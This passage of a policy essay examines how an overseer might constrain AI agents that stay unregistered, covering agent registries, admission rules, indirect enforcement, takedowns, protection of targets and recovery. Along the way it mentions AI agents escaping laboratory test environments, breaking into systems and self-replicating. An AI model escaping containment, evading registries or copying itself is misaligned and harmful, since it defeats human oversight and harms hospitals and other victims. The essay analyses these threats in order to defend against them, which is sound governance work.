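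This is a serious warning for a coverage-first overseer of AI agents. It could announce that it had registered 50,000 shopping assistants, an impressive figure, while the test environments of a few large laboratories remained as poorly contained as they were in July 2026. Moore's complaint about tax offices is in effect a severity-first argument, since he wants them to spend less time on small outsiders and more on large taxpayers whose names they already have.

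The main reply is that a register can become useful later, even if many people on it do nothing at first. Brockmeyer and Smith report an experiment on companies in Costa Rica that had registered for tax but filed no returns. A credible email threatening enforcement increased the share that paid by 3.4 percentage points and the average payment by $15. Compliance rose further when the email included details of the company's transactions that others had reported. The effect lasted into the medium term, unlike that of the American reminders, perhaps because a company that has seen evidence of its own sales expects the tax office to keep watching. The companies also reported more of their transactions with other companies, which gave the tax office new leads.

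An email costs almost nothing, less even than the modest fifteen dollars, but the tax office could send it only because it had a working address and some independent information about what each company was doing. Moore accepts part of this argument. In *Pathways into the Tax Net*, Groening and Moore describe registers that include too many unproductive taxpayers and record their identities inaccurately. They expect most of these problems to disappear as tax offices go digital and connect their systems to those of other public bodies.

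A dormant registry entry for an AI agent would be useful only if an overseer could still use it to reach a person. An owner might register an agent in March, replace it in May and change email address in June. The overseer could require owners to confirm their entries every few months and remove any they don't confirm. This would lower its coverage figure, but the remaining entries would be more useful.

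### Identifying machines

American drone rules are the closest existing equivalent to a register of AI agents, because they identify machines as well as their owners. The Federal Aviation Administration opened a register for small drones in December 2015. A court ruled in 2017 that the agency had no power to make hobbyists register, and Congress restored the requirement later that year. Hobbyists' drones under 250 grams are exempt.

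A register alone doesn't help someone who sees a strange drone over a stadium. The FAA therefore added a rule called Remote ID, which it began to enforce in March 2024. Drones that need to be registered must generally broadcast an identifier, their position, and the location of their operator or take-off point. People nearby can pick up the signal but can't look up the owner's name. The FAA can match the identifier to its register and help the police find the owner.

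Of the four abilities an overseer needs, the broadcast helps with detection and the register helps with tracing, but neither stops the drone. A smuggler can also switch off the transmitter or build a drone without one, so the number of registered drones is a poor measure of compliance. To measure compliance, the FAA would need to detect drones independently, for example with radar or cameras, and count how many were broadcasting.

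Remote ID can still make a smuggler's drone easier to spot. If nearly every law-abiding drone broadcasts an ID, one that appears on radar without a signal deserves attention. The same approach works much less well for AI agents, because an undeclared agent is hard to pick out among a website's human visitors. An identifier would help most in places that only agents use, such as an interface built for software, where an agent without one would stand out.

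Another problem is that agents are easy to copy, whereas a hobbyist who uses one registration number for several drones still has to buy each drone. A register of agents would need to record how many copies each principal is running, and the overseer would need some way to check that number.

### Who comes in, and who doesn't

Outsiders who respond to registration drives are atypical. In Benin, Benhassine and colleagues used pre-experiment data to identify unregistered businesses that already resembled registered ones. These made up about 18% of the unregistered businesses, and the full package brought in 27% of them. Men, people with a secondary education and traders outside the city's main market were also more likely to register. Targeting such groups cut the cost per registration to about $500–600. In Brazil, too, the inspectors seem mostly to have completed registrations that businesses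 had already begun.

Established companies with lawyers, and with customers who expect registration, would probably be the first to register their AI agents. Small businesses that hadn't heard of the rule might register after a letter or a visit. Owners who had decided that registering wasn't worth it would need a credible threat, and criminals would not register even then.

Suppose there are 1,000 unregistered agents. Ordinary companies run 600 of them, and each of these agents causes 1 unit of harm per year. Owners who want to avoid the cost run another 350, which cause 4 units each, and criminals run the last 50, which cause 100 units each. A drive that registered everyone except the criminals would cover 95% of the agents. But those agents cause only 2,000 of the 7,000 units of harm, so even if they all complied perfectly, more than 70% of the harm would remain.

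The example assumes that the most harmful owners know what they are doing and hide because of it. This is reasonable for fraud, but much less so for accidents. A company whose agent will escape next month doesn't know that yet, so it has no special reason to stay off the register. Careless companies may be slower to register than careful ones, but an overseer can reach them with a letter or a visit. A register should do more to reduce accidents than crime, provided that registration leads to better containment.

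An overseer can test whether getting owners to register their agents reduces harm. A cloud company could identify a few thousand customers who appear to run unregistered agents, and the overseer could write to a random half of them, asking them to register. A year later, it would compare how many victims had complained about each half, including any owners it could trace who had ignored the letter or closed their accounts. If the half that received letters had many more registrations but just as many complaints, the overseer should spend its next unit of effort on something else.

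## Can outsiders be constrained through those who deal with them?

A criminal who runs an AI agent and ignores an overseer may still need customers, a bank account or rented computers. The overseer can often reach the businesses that provide these things even when it can't find the criminal. Indirect enforcement means penalising those businesses for dealing with outsiders or getting them to turn outsiders away.

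### Fake firms in Ecuador

In 2016 Ecuador's tax authority used indirect enforcement against firms that existed only to sell false receipts. Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues (2023), in *Ghosting the Tax Authority*, call them "ghost firms". (The ghosts in earlier sections are people who file no tax return.) A real company would buy a receipt for goods it had never received, deduct the imaginary cost and pay less tax. Pursuing the sellers directly was nearly hopeless, because their official owners could be shell companies, dead people or victims of identity theft, and a ghost firm that closed could soon reopen under another name.

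The authority drew up a list of suspects from audits, whistle-blowers and tax records. The most obvious suspects reported little or no income, although other companies claimed to have bought a great deal from them. Officials tried to contact each suspect, published the names of those they couldn't find, and removed any that proved they were real. About 7% of the suspects dropped out, leaving 811 ghost firms.

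The authority then turned to the clients. It sent 2,382 notices about corporate income tax to 1,589 companies, chosen mainly for the size of their false deductions. Each company had ten business days to correct its returns and pay the tax, interest and fines. Within 90 days, 25% of the notices had led to a corrected return that claimed lower costs. The companies that responded reported an extra $20.6 million in tax, 81% more than they had originally declared and more than $44,000 per company. That is about $8,600 per notice, and sending a notice cost almost nothing once the authority had its list.

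The estimate is fairly convincing, because Carrillo and colleagues compare each corrected return with the company's own earlier return for the same year, and companies that received no notice seldom amended an old return to pay more tax. On average, a company that responded removed 98 cents of deductions for every dollar in its notice. But some companies then claimed more for labour, stock or finance, so total costs fell by only 72 cents. The $20.6 million also measures the tax companies reported rather than the tax the authority collected.

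The clients were easier to pursue because they were mostly large, established companies that couldn't disappear. Those that received notices were about as likely to close by 2017 as those that didn't. The authority also had a record of who had dealt with whom, because a company had to identify its supplier to claim a deduction. There is no such record for AI agents. A company that hires an anonymous agent to write code doesn't have to tell anyone, so an AI overseer would first have to require businesses to record which agents they deal with.

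The case also shows why a registration check isn't enough. Ghost firms had registered addresses and issued valid-looking receipts, so a client that checked only its supplier's registration would have accepted them. The authority found the ghost firms by comparing what they reported with what others reported about them.

The ghost firms' clients in Ecuador had chosen to deal with them and gained from it. Penalising Hugging Face would have achieved nothing, because it didn't choose to deal with the agents that broke into it in July 2026. When an agent steals, the overseer has to look for other businesses that had a choice about dealing with it, such as the company that rented it a computer or the exchange that handled the stolen money.

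### Getting outsiders to join

Ecuador's authority wanted money from the clients and did not expect the ghost firms to reform. Governments have also used pressure on insiders to make outsiders join.

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Members also agreed to stop trading these chemicals with countries that hadn't joined, and later stopped importing some products that contained them from those countries. A country outside the agreement could keep making the chemicals, but each new member reduced the number of countries it could sell them to. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

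The trade limits were only one reason membership grew. A fund also paid poorer members' costs of switching, and chemical companies developed substitutes. These changes came within a few years of one another, so no one can tell from that growth how much each contributed. Membership didn't end evasion. In the 1990s, smugglers sold the chemicals in countries that had already banned them.

Patagonian toothfish, often sold in restaurants as Chilean sea bass, lives in remote southern waters that are expensive to patrol. Since 2000, the countries that manage these waters have required a document for each catch, which officials check when a ship lands the fish and when the fish enters a member country. Poachers could still catch the fish, but they found it harder to sell in the main markets. Known poaching later declined, but governments had also increased patrols and blacklisted ships, so the documents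 weren't the only cause. Captains could also lie on the form, and some reported suspiciously large catches from just outside the managed waters.

The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls. Banks elsewhere then check customers from those countries more carefully or stop serving them. Many governments have passed new laws to get off the lists. But lenders and donors often press for the same reforms, and a government can pass a law without enforcing it. The lists also hurt people who have done nothing wrong, because a bank may find it cheaper to drop all the charities and money-transfer companies in a country than to check each one.

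These measures pressured outsiders who needed something from insiders, whether chemicals, a market for fish or banking services. An anonymous AI operator may have similar needs, but it can escape pressure more easily because, unlike a country, it can close and reopen under another name.

### Email and phone calls

Under an admission rule, governed parties refuse to deal with anyone who can't show registration or identity. Large email providers already use one. For years, almost anyone could send a message that appeared to come from a bank. Authentication lets the receiving provider check that the sender controls the internet domain in the address. In 2022 Gmail began requiring some form of authentication for all messages to its users. The number of unauthenticated messages users received then fell by 75%, according to Google's *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*.

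Since February 2024, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts has had to authenticate them, avoid sending unwanted mail and make it easy to unsubscribe. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* describes tougher enforcement from November 2025, including permanent rejection of some messages that break the rules. Valimail, which sells authentication services, relays Google's first-year figures in *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, and 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice.

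These figures measure compliance, and the effect on fraud is less clear. According to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, users reported 35% fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. But Google credits new security features in Gmail, so the drop doesn't show what effect the rule for bulk senders had.

Scammers can also authenticate. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) examined business email from 2020 and early 2021, before the new rules. In that data, 10.4% of phishing messages passed DMARC, a standard check that the address is genuine, while fewer than half of legitimate messages did. Rejecting all mail that failed the check would have blocked about 90% of the phishing but also more than half of the legitimate mail. Gmail's rule gives legitimate senders a reason to authenticate, so over time rejecting mail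 that fails blocks less legitimate mail.

American phone companies adopted a similar technology with less success. Since 2021 the large ones have had to attach a digital signature to calls on their modern networks, indicating how sure they are that the caller has the right to use the number shown. Many automated scam calls still got through, partly because scammers can rent real numbers and older parts of the network can't carry the signature. The incentives also differ, since Google could lose users if their inboxes filled with junk, whereas some small phone companies earn money by passing on scammers' calls.

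Acting against single operations did more to reduce particular scams. In 2022 the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone companies, ordered them to stop carrying calls from one group offering fake car warranties. Those calls dropped sharply. The phone network was a chokepoint, a service that many outsiders need and that an overseer can regulate. The regulator used it to stop one very large operation without identifying every dishonest caller.

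Email and phone calls also differ in how many insiders the outsider needs. A spammer needs to reach many inboxes, so if providers with 80% of inboxes refuse its messages, it loses 80% of its audience. A scam caller needs only one phone company that will pass its calls to the others. An AI agent looking for a computer to run on is like the scam caller, because if 19 out of 20 cloud companies turn it away, it can rent from the twentieth. An agent that sells fake investments to the public is more like the spammer, because every bank that blocks its payments costs it some victims. An overseer that works through suppliers of computing power therefore has to cover nearly all of them, but one that works through banks can prevent some fraud by covering only a few of the largest.

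### Refusing unregistered agents

Blycha and colleagues apply the same idea to AI agents in the registry they propose as part of their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). Each agent would have an entry linking it to an identified person or company and to machine-readable documents setting out what it may do. An organisation that adopted the admission rule would check the credentials of other organisations' agents and refuse any agent without them. It would accept a copy of an agent only if the copy's credential could be traced to the registered original. It would also bar its own unregistered agents from its systems, so an employee couldn't quietly introduce one.

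Blycha and colleagues compare this rule to a bank's refusal to open an account for someone it can't identify. An organisation could adopt the rule without waiting for a new law or for anyone else to join. They report that some banks already take the cruder step of blocking other companies' agents from customer accounts, because the banks can't tell what the customer has authorised.

The rule would also restrict agents with no owner. Every entry in AULA must have a responsible person, and an agent that lost its owner would lose its authority when its credential expired. It could keep running, but it would have to steal computing power or data if it couldn't find a seller who ignored the rule. Blycha and colleagues accept that AULA wouldn't stop a self-replicating agent from breaking into devices, and that people with enough means and motive could stay outside it.

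They also argue for registration from the start, partly because an agent that registers late has no record of who authorised its earlier actions. Unregistered agents also accumulate while governments wait, especially if the agents can copy themselves, so the registered share falls.

The harm from delay depends on how long agents last. If most owners replace their agents every few months, a rule that applied only to new agents would soon cover nearly everyone who obeys it, even if it started late. Delay does more harm when agents run for years or copy themselves. Starting early has a drawback too, since a government might have to choose a format before anyone knows which details about an agent are useful.

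The simulation comparing AULA with today's controls has no results yet, so it can't yet support the claim that harm falls as more agents register. The admission rule is described as something an organisation could adopt immediately, but the standard credential that one organisation's agent would show another, and the technical rules for revoking it, have not been defined. For now, an organisation would have to use something simpler, such as a list of partners whose agents it already knows.

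### When refusal pays

An organisation may be free to adopt an admission rule on its own and still have good reason not to. In an invented example, a shop receives 1,000 orders a day from AI agents. It makes $2 on each honest order and loses $50 on each fraudulent one. Nine of the orders are fraudulent, and the people behind them never register. The table shows what the shop would gain or lose each day by refusing all unregistered agents.

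| Registered orders | Honest unregistered orders | Profit lost by refusing | Fraud avoided | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 891 | $1,782 | $450 | –$1,332 |
| 500 | 491 | $982 | $450 | –$532 |
| 766 | 225 | $450 | $450 | $0 |
| 900 | 91 | $182 | $450 | +$268 |

Refusing orders from unregistered agents is very expensive for a shop when only a tenth of orders come from registered ones. Once about 77% do, the rule pays for itself, because fewer honest customers are still unregistered and fraudsters make up a larger share of those who are. Other shops would then start refusing unregistered agents too, which would give the remaining honest owners a strong reason to register.

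So coverage effort can have increasing returns. The earlier budget model assumed that each unit of effort brought in the same number of agents, with the caveat that the last outsiders would be the hardest to find. With an admission rule, the overseer may only need to raise registration to the point where businesses start refusing unregistered agents for their own reasons. An overseer that stopped at 60% registration could spend a lot of money and get few businesses to adopt the rule. If it can't afford to reach that point across the whole economy, it could concentrate on one industry.

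The share of agents that must be registered before a business will refuse the rest varies between industries. A bank that could lose $50,000 to a fraudulent transfer might refuse unregistered agents even when almost nobody had registered. A news website that loses a fraction of a cent when an unknown agent reads an article might never refuse them. A business might also refuse them earlier if its honest customers would register to keep dealing with it. Customers are less likely to register if they can easily go to a rival, but a company that wants to email its customers can't do without Gmail, which has more than 2.5 billion users. One very large business could therefore start the spread of registration when a thousand small shops could not.

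### Making the check compulsory

A law could require every business to check, so that no shop would lose customers to a less careful rival. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes penalties for businesses that buy an advanced AI model or its services without checking that the model is registered, and suggests a similar duty for agents. Employers can already face penalties for hiring someone without checking that the person has permission to work, and banks must check that a company is properly registered before opening an account for it.

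The duty would spread enforcement across thousands of businesses. It would also put pressure on foreign developers, because no business in the country could lawfully buy an unregistered model.

Registration could then work as an off switch. If a government found that an agent had broken the law, it could revoke the agent's registration, and everyone who dealt with the agent would have to stop. Buyers might have to check a model's status every time they used it. Revocation would cut off the agent's business without stopping the program itself. Hastily revoking a popular model's registration could also do serious damage by disrupting hospitals and banks that relied on it.

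Hadfield leaves open whether a company should have to check when it downloads an open-weight model and uses it internally. She answers for now that such models are considerably smaller than GPT-4, and she would start requiring registration just above GPT-4. That answer is no longer enough, because the best open-weight models now follow closely behind the best public ones. A duty to check could still bind a company that uses an open-weight model internally, but a person who runs one at home doesn't have to deal with anyone who would check.

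Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a later proposal that puts less pressure on businesses, an identity system that participants designed at a workshop in August. An agent would carry a pseudonymous identifier, like a licence plate, which a registry could trace to its principal when necessary. A business could ignore the identifier, confirm that it exists, or ask for more, such as proof of what the principal has authorised. The system could start without a new law. But because the checks are optional, few businesses have a reason to insist on identifiers while few agents have them, as with the shop.

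Rewards could encourage early registration. Blycha and colleagues describe Werbach's tiered plan in *Agents, Inc*. The plan resembles company law, and its basic registration would give an agent an identifier. Standard registration would record details such as the responsible company and the data the agent may use, and would give that company some legal protection in return. Full registration would add a bond, money set aside to pay for possible harm, and a procedure for settling disputes. The legal protection might attract honest companies before their customers insisted on registration. But if it reduced the compensation victims could recover, victims would bear the cost of getting more companies to register.

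Engineers have already built parts of such systems. Protocols such as the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent, which lets them communicate, can work with software that checks an agent's identity and permissions. Blycha and colleagues point out that these checks don't establish who is legally responsible for the agent.

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which users register themselves and their agents with a central provider and decide which other agents may contact theirs. An approved agent receives a token that expires after a set time or number of requests, which limits the damage if someone takes over the agent. The system slowed agents very little in tests. But it relies on an outside service to confirm that each user is human, and Syros and colleagues assume that criminals can still register malicious agents under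 their own names.

*OpenAgenet / OAN White Paper* (Xu, 2026) describes a Chinese network with more layers of approval. A registrar checks the evidence about an agent, a central service accepts or rejects it, and separate directories then help others find it. Each directory may list only agents in its authorised fields, so a directory approved for manufacturing could not automatically list medical agents.

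| Proposal | Who checks an agent | Must they check? | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AULA (Blycha and colleagues) | Any organisation that adopts the rule | Not unless a government requires it | Design, with a simulation under way |
| Legal duty (Hadfield) | Businesses that deal with the agent | Yes | Proposal |
| Pseudonymous identifiers (Hadfield and colleagues) | Businesses that deal with the agent | No | Workshop design |
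| SAGA (Syros and colleagues) | The provider and the agent receiving the request | Yes, within the system | Tested prototype |
| OpenAgenet (Xu) | The network's operators and the agents that use it | Yes, within the network | Prototype and public pilot |

If several of these systems survive, each will have its own insiders. An Australian shop would have to decide whether to trust an agent registered only in China. If it didn't, it would be treating an honest foreign company the same way as an anonymous fraudster. Hadfield argues that private registries can manage relations only among their members and the parties to a transaction, so public registration would be needed to protect anyone else an agent harms.

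### What admission rules cost

Admission rules turn away some people who have done everything right. Hager and Petrlic found that email providers sometimes reject correctly authenticated messages because domain name lookups fail. An agent registry could fail in the same way. If the shop above refused all unregistered agents and its checks failed 1% of the time, it would wrongly refuse nine of its 900 registered orders a day, as many as the fraudulent orders it stopped. The shop would lose only $18 a day in profit, so it would have little reason to fix the problem, but the nine customers might lose much more, especially if the business were a pharmacy or a bank. An overseer that made admission rules compulsory should therefore also require businesses to offer another way in, such as a phone line answered by a person.

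People who never use agents could be affected too, because undeclared agents can pass as human visitors, and a website can refuse them only by asking everyone to prove they are human. Hadfield and colleagues mention this burden as a reason to keep identity checks light and ask for more only before risky actions, such as opening a bank account or renting AI chips. This would work best for services that already identify their customers. A bank could add a question about agents to its existing checks, but a recipe website would have to start identifying its readers.

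Registration also creates a record of what people do, since a registry that logged every check would show which clinics, lawyers and political groups someone's agent had contacted. Under AULA, the public record wouldn't name an agent's owner, and the registrar would disclose the name only as the law allowed. In the workshop design, a neutral third party could hold sensitive information and release it through a legal process if an agent caused harm. An agent could also show each business a different identifier, so businesses couldn't match their records.

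Showing each company a different identifier for the same person protects privacy, but it makes it harder to catch a criminal who splits an attack between several companies, because they can't tell that the requests come from one person. The registry could link the requests, but only if it kept records that threaten privacy. A reasonable compromise is to let the registry match identifiers only after a company reports a suspected attack, and to have a court or an independent auditor review its searches.

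Outsiders can also build their own market, as Russia did with its tanker fleet. Hadfield and colleagues worry that agents shut out of ordinary finance would turn to cryptocurrency, which has no general identity check and no easy way to reverse a payment. They suggest that developers train agents to avoid unregulated currencies unless a human approves. This would help with agents that run on those developers' models, but not with open-weight models that someone has retrained.

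People in Ecuador adjusted to a chokepoint without leaving the market. Businesses had to pay for any purchase above $5,000 through the formal financial system, so a false sale above that amount would have left a trace at a bank. Carrillo and colleagues found a cluster of false sales just below $5,000 and very few above it. The threshold limited the size of false sales but not their number. A rule that checked agents only when a payment exceeded a certain amount would have the same weakness unless it applied to each principal's combined total, as a registration threshold does.

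## What protects against agents that stay out of reach?

Some agents will stay outside the enforcement boundary even if every willing owner registers and most businesses refuse to deal with unregistered agents. An overseer can still limit the damage those agents do by helping likely victims protect themselves, disrupting attacks and helping victims recover. Neither coverage-first nor severity-first includes this work, so it is a third use for the same budget.

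Protection reduces the harm from both inside and outside agents, because a well-defended hospital is harder to break into no matter who owns the agent. Suppose that in the earlier budget model, one unit of effort on protection cut the harm from every agent by 5%. Average harm in the lax market would fall from 7.20 to 6.84, which is better than the 6.94 from severity effort. In the strict market it would fall from 4.40 to 4.18, slightly worse than the 4.16 from coverage effort.

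The 5% is invented, like the model's other numbers, but an overseer can work out how effective protection has to be. Protection is the best use of the next unit of effort if it cuts total harm by more than about 3.6% in the lax market, or 5.5% in the strict one. It also gives registered agents no reason to leave, and it reduces the harm done by any that leave anyway.

### Preparing before a capability spreads

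The best time to protect a target is before attackers can exploit its weaknesses. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls this period the "adaptation buffer". It begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability and ends when that capability is widely available.

Training the best model gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. A government can therefore keep track of the few companies at the frontier, but it can't keep a particular ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from everyone for long. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, governments could limit the spread of nuclear weapons partly because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck, and even then the effort took decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation.

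Toner would use the buffer to train the operators of critical infrastructure, build defensive tools with the best available models, and plan for recovery from large attacks. Governments and companies can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of a dangerous capability or forecasting it earlier. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) also recommends adaptation in addition to limits on what AI systems can do.

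Preparation finishes in time only if

time to notice + time to build a defence + time to install it < time until the capability spreads

Suppose defenders need one month to notice a new hacking ability, three to fix the software it threatens and four to get the fix installed. That adds up to eight months, but open-weight models are only six or seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. Attackers would therefore have the ability before all the fixes were installed, though some targets would already be protected.

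The capability also has to appear first in models whose developers will share what they find with defenders. A defence has to exist, and the work on it must not tip off attackers. Toner warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer. She is also less confident that adaptation would protect people from AI systems that escape human control, because societies have long experience with people misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than people.

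### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a free programming language that runs about 70% of websites. On 21 October 2026 its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run commands on a web server. The case is a reasonable test of the buffer argument because restricted AI models had helped to expose the danger. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that OpenAI had a programme giving open-source projects access to its otherwise restricted cybersecurity models.

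The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer noticed one of the underlying problems in 2024 while fixing something else. Every repair the security team considered had a serious drawback, such as breaking other people's software, and the team needed a consensus to choose one. Nobody had yet shown how to attack the flaw, so work stalled for months. The Foundation now calls the delay "a structural failure". The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) reports that a limited budget had also confined the 2024 audit to the most critical parts of the code.

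On 30 July 2026 the security firm Calif began a new audit under OpenAI's programme. Twelve days later it reported a way to take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem that day. The Foundation made the fix its top priority, and it was ready 71 days after the report. Large hosting companies received it in advance, so that much of the web would be safe before attackers learned where the flaw was.

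The secret partly leaked. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that rumours spread online and that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. The Foundation brought its announcement forward by a day. The Foundation also accuses Chainguard, a software company that had the patch early, of releasing it before the agreed time, which let attackers study the fix before most users had it.

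InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches. Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that OpenAI had said AI found the flaws before attackers did. That could still be true, since Calif's report came 67 days before the attempt Amazon recorded. Whittaker, in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* (2026), thinks some highly skilled attackers either stole the details or found the flaws themselves. If they stole the details, the defenders' own preparations gave them a head start.

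Attacks multiplied after the patches were released. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* that the operators of a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, had joined in within two days. Yet CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) found no mass exploitation in the first five days, although 1,187 internet addresses had sent attacks to the servers CrowdSec monitors. Still, Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China compromised 24 firewalls in an operation that reached four countries.

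### How much the preparation helped

Hundreds of websites went offline as a precaution. In *PHP2Shell postmortem*, Irei (2026) asks whether defenders overreacted. The quiet outcome could mean that the preparation worked or that the danger was smaller than it looked.

Evidence from decoy servers suggests that luck played a large part. The security company GreyNoise runs deliberately vulnerable servers to watch attackers. Its *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) counted 209,276 attempted attacks across the company's network by 28 October. Only two succeeded, both from the same address. Patching can't explain the failures, because these servers were unpatched. CrowdSec's simpler explanation is that no public attack method yet worked reliably on a standard PHP installation. If the flaws had been easier to exploit, the same 71 days of preparation might have ended in mass break-ins.

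Building the fix was also quicker than getting people to install it. Greig cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, at least 758,000 of them on versions too old to receive any fix. The security group Cisco Talos estimates that about half of all vulnerable systems may never get the patch. InfoQ reports that many operators were still working out whether they used PHP on the day of the release. An overseer could have helped in August by asking hospitals and public agencies, without saying why, to list the software they run.

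Publishing the fix puts servers that are never updated in danger sooner, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and no longer need a powerful model to find the hole. The best protection for these servers is a filter run by someone else. CrowdSec had one in place almost four hours before the official fix, and a hosting company can use such a filter to block malicious requests before they reach customers who haven't updated.

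*PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) describes another serious flaw that became public two days after the October patches, before a fix was ready. The developers were still preparing the fix four weeks later. AI tools have also given them many more reports to read. The PHP Foundation says that between July and October its security team published 15 flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Finding flaws now takes much less effort, but people still make the decisions and work on every patch.

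Modest, well-timed funding probably helped. The PHP Foundation (2026) announced a grant-funded security team in May, and by August it could assign several people to the flaws full time. Reid and colleagues argue that controls for open environments depend increasingly on public infrastructure and collective action. PHP fits that description, because millions of websites benefit from a repair that none of them has much reason to pay for. Overseers may therefore prevent more harm by directing additional effort to a small software foundation than to any single hospital.

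These accounts are evidence of how fast defenders can respond when AI exposes a weakness. They don't establish that the attackers used AI agents, but the speed of the response would matter just as much if every attacker were an agent.

### What takedowns achieve

An overseer can also disrupt an operation without knowing who runs it. Decoy servers help with detection because nobody has an honest reason to visit a server that offers nothing. AWSInsider's *AWS Pulls Back the Curtain on 'MadPot,' Its Internal Security Intelligence Tech* (2023) describes Amazon's decoy system, which had helped the company find and neutralise botnets for over a decade. The same system recorded the PHP attack on 17 October.

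The best evidence on how long disruption lasts comes from botnets and from "booters", websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it stops working. A booter subscription can cost a few tens of dollars a month. University of Cambridge researchers measured how several police operations affected the number of attacks. The table also includes two well-known cases involving other kinds of crime.

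| Operation | Immediate effect | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Internet providers disconnect McColo, a hosting company popular with spammers (2008) | Worldwide spam falls by more than half | A few months |
| A hacking forum closes its market for booters (2016) | Attacks fall | 13 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter sites, with arrests (December 2018) | Attacks fall by a third | At least 10 weeks |
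| Police in several countries seize the servers of the Emotet botnet (January 2021) | The botnet stops working | About ten months |
| Police seize dozens of booter sites (December 2022) | Attacks fall by 20–40% | Six weeks at most |
| Police seize more booter sites (May 2023) | Little change | – |

Cutting attacks by a third for ten weeks prevents a little over three weeks' worth of attacks. The police would need about five such operations to sustain that reduction for a year, and the 2023 result suggests that repeating them may weaken the effect.

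The effects of broad operations lasted longer than those of narrow ones. Seizing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly, and publicity about court cases had no consistent effect, while closing the forum's market made every seller harder to find. After the seizures of December 2022, more than half of the sites came back, typically within a day, but with 80–90% fewer visitors. The seizures had damaged the sellers' reputations more than their computers. Britain's National Crime Agency targeted buyers instead, using search adverts to warn young people that booters are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during the campaign, while attacks on American targets continued to rise.

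Emotet stayed offline longest, probably because the police took control of the whole network and used its update system to remove the program from victims' computers. It still returned, because some of the people who knew how to rebuild it were free.

These results carry over best to criminals who sell access to their agents. Such a seller needs customers to find and trust the service, so a takedown can hurt the business even if the agents are running again the next day. A thief who uses an agent privately has no customers to lose and can start a new copy on another server within minutes. The overseer would then have to take away something harder to replace, such as rented computing power or a way to cash out stolen money.

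Self-replicating agents would be even harder to remove. If their numbers doubled every three days, the population would recover from the loss of 90% of its copies in about ten days. The police might also have no update system to take over. Lasting relief would have to come from protecting devices by closing the weakness that let the agents in.

### When the attack comes from abroad

Suppose agents on a rented server in China attack an American hospital. American officials can't order the hosting company to switch the server off, and a formal request for legal help often takes months. A Chinese official could have the server switched off the same day.

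A direct line between governments could save much of that time. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents after a summit that month. There is no public account of who answers it, what counts as an incident, how quickly the other side must reply, or whether anyone has used it. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, December 2026) reports that when the two presidents met again in November, Donald Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

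The two governments have a common interest in stopping criminals and escaped agents. In essays published by Brookings, American and Chinese members of an unofficial dialogue that began in 2019 discuss whether the governments could cooperate against the misuse of AI by people outside government. Cooperation is least likely when a government is behind the attack or tolerates it. If the reports about the PHP firewalls are right, a message through the channel would have gone to the country the hackers were linked to.

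The channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an American laboratory's agents escaped during a test and broke into a Chinese ministry, a quick admission might persuade China that the attack wasn't deliberate. But a laboratory can't report an escape it hasn't noticed, so a quick admission depends on the laboratory detecting the escape quickly.

### Recovering afterwards

Good recovery reduces the damage from an attack that nobody stopped and can make attacks less profitable. Suppose a hospital loses $1 million for each day its records are locked, and a criminal's agent demands $2 million to unlock them. If rebuilding the records would take 20 days, paying looks sensible. If the hospital can restore them in one day from a backup that the agent couldn't reach, it will refuse. Once enough hospitals can do this, the criminal has less reason to attack any of them.

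An overseer could pay for rehearsals as well as backups, because a hospital that has never tried to restore its records may find that it can't. Recovery can't make stolen medical records private again or undo a death. Victims of an untraceable agent also have nobody to sue. A compensation fund would help them, but charging registered companies for it would make registration more expensive and could increase leakage.

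### Does protection reward inaction?

Critics can object that spending on defence leaves outsiders unpunished. Fraudsters keep trying, victims bear the cost and inconvenience of protecting themselves, and the overseer can report fewer losses without having caught anyone. The chance of punishment stays close to zero, so more people may take up fraud. Developers might also become less careful if they expect someone else to protect the targets their agents could harm.

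Protection can also move harm from one victim to another. A thief who sees an alarm on one house may try the next. In the 1990s the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied a radio tracker that owners could hide in their cars. Thieves couldn't tell which cars had one, so thefts fell for everyone in cities where trackers were common. Decoy servers could have a similar effect, since an attacker can't easily tell them from real ones. Repairs to shared software like PHP also avoid much of the problem, because they protect a whole class of targets.

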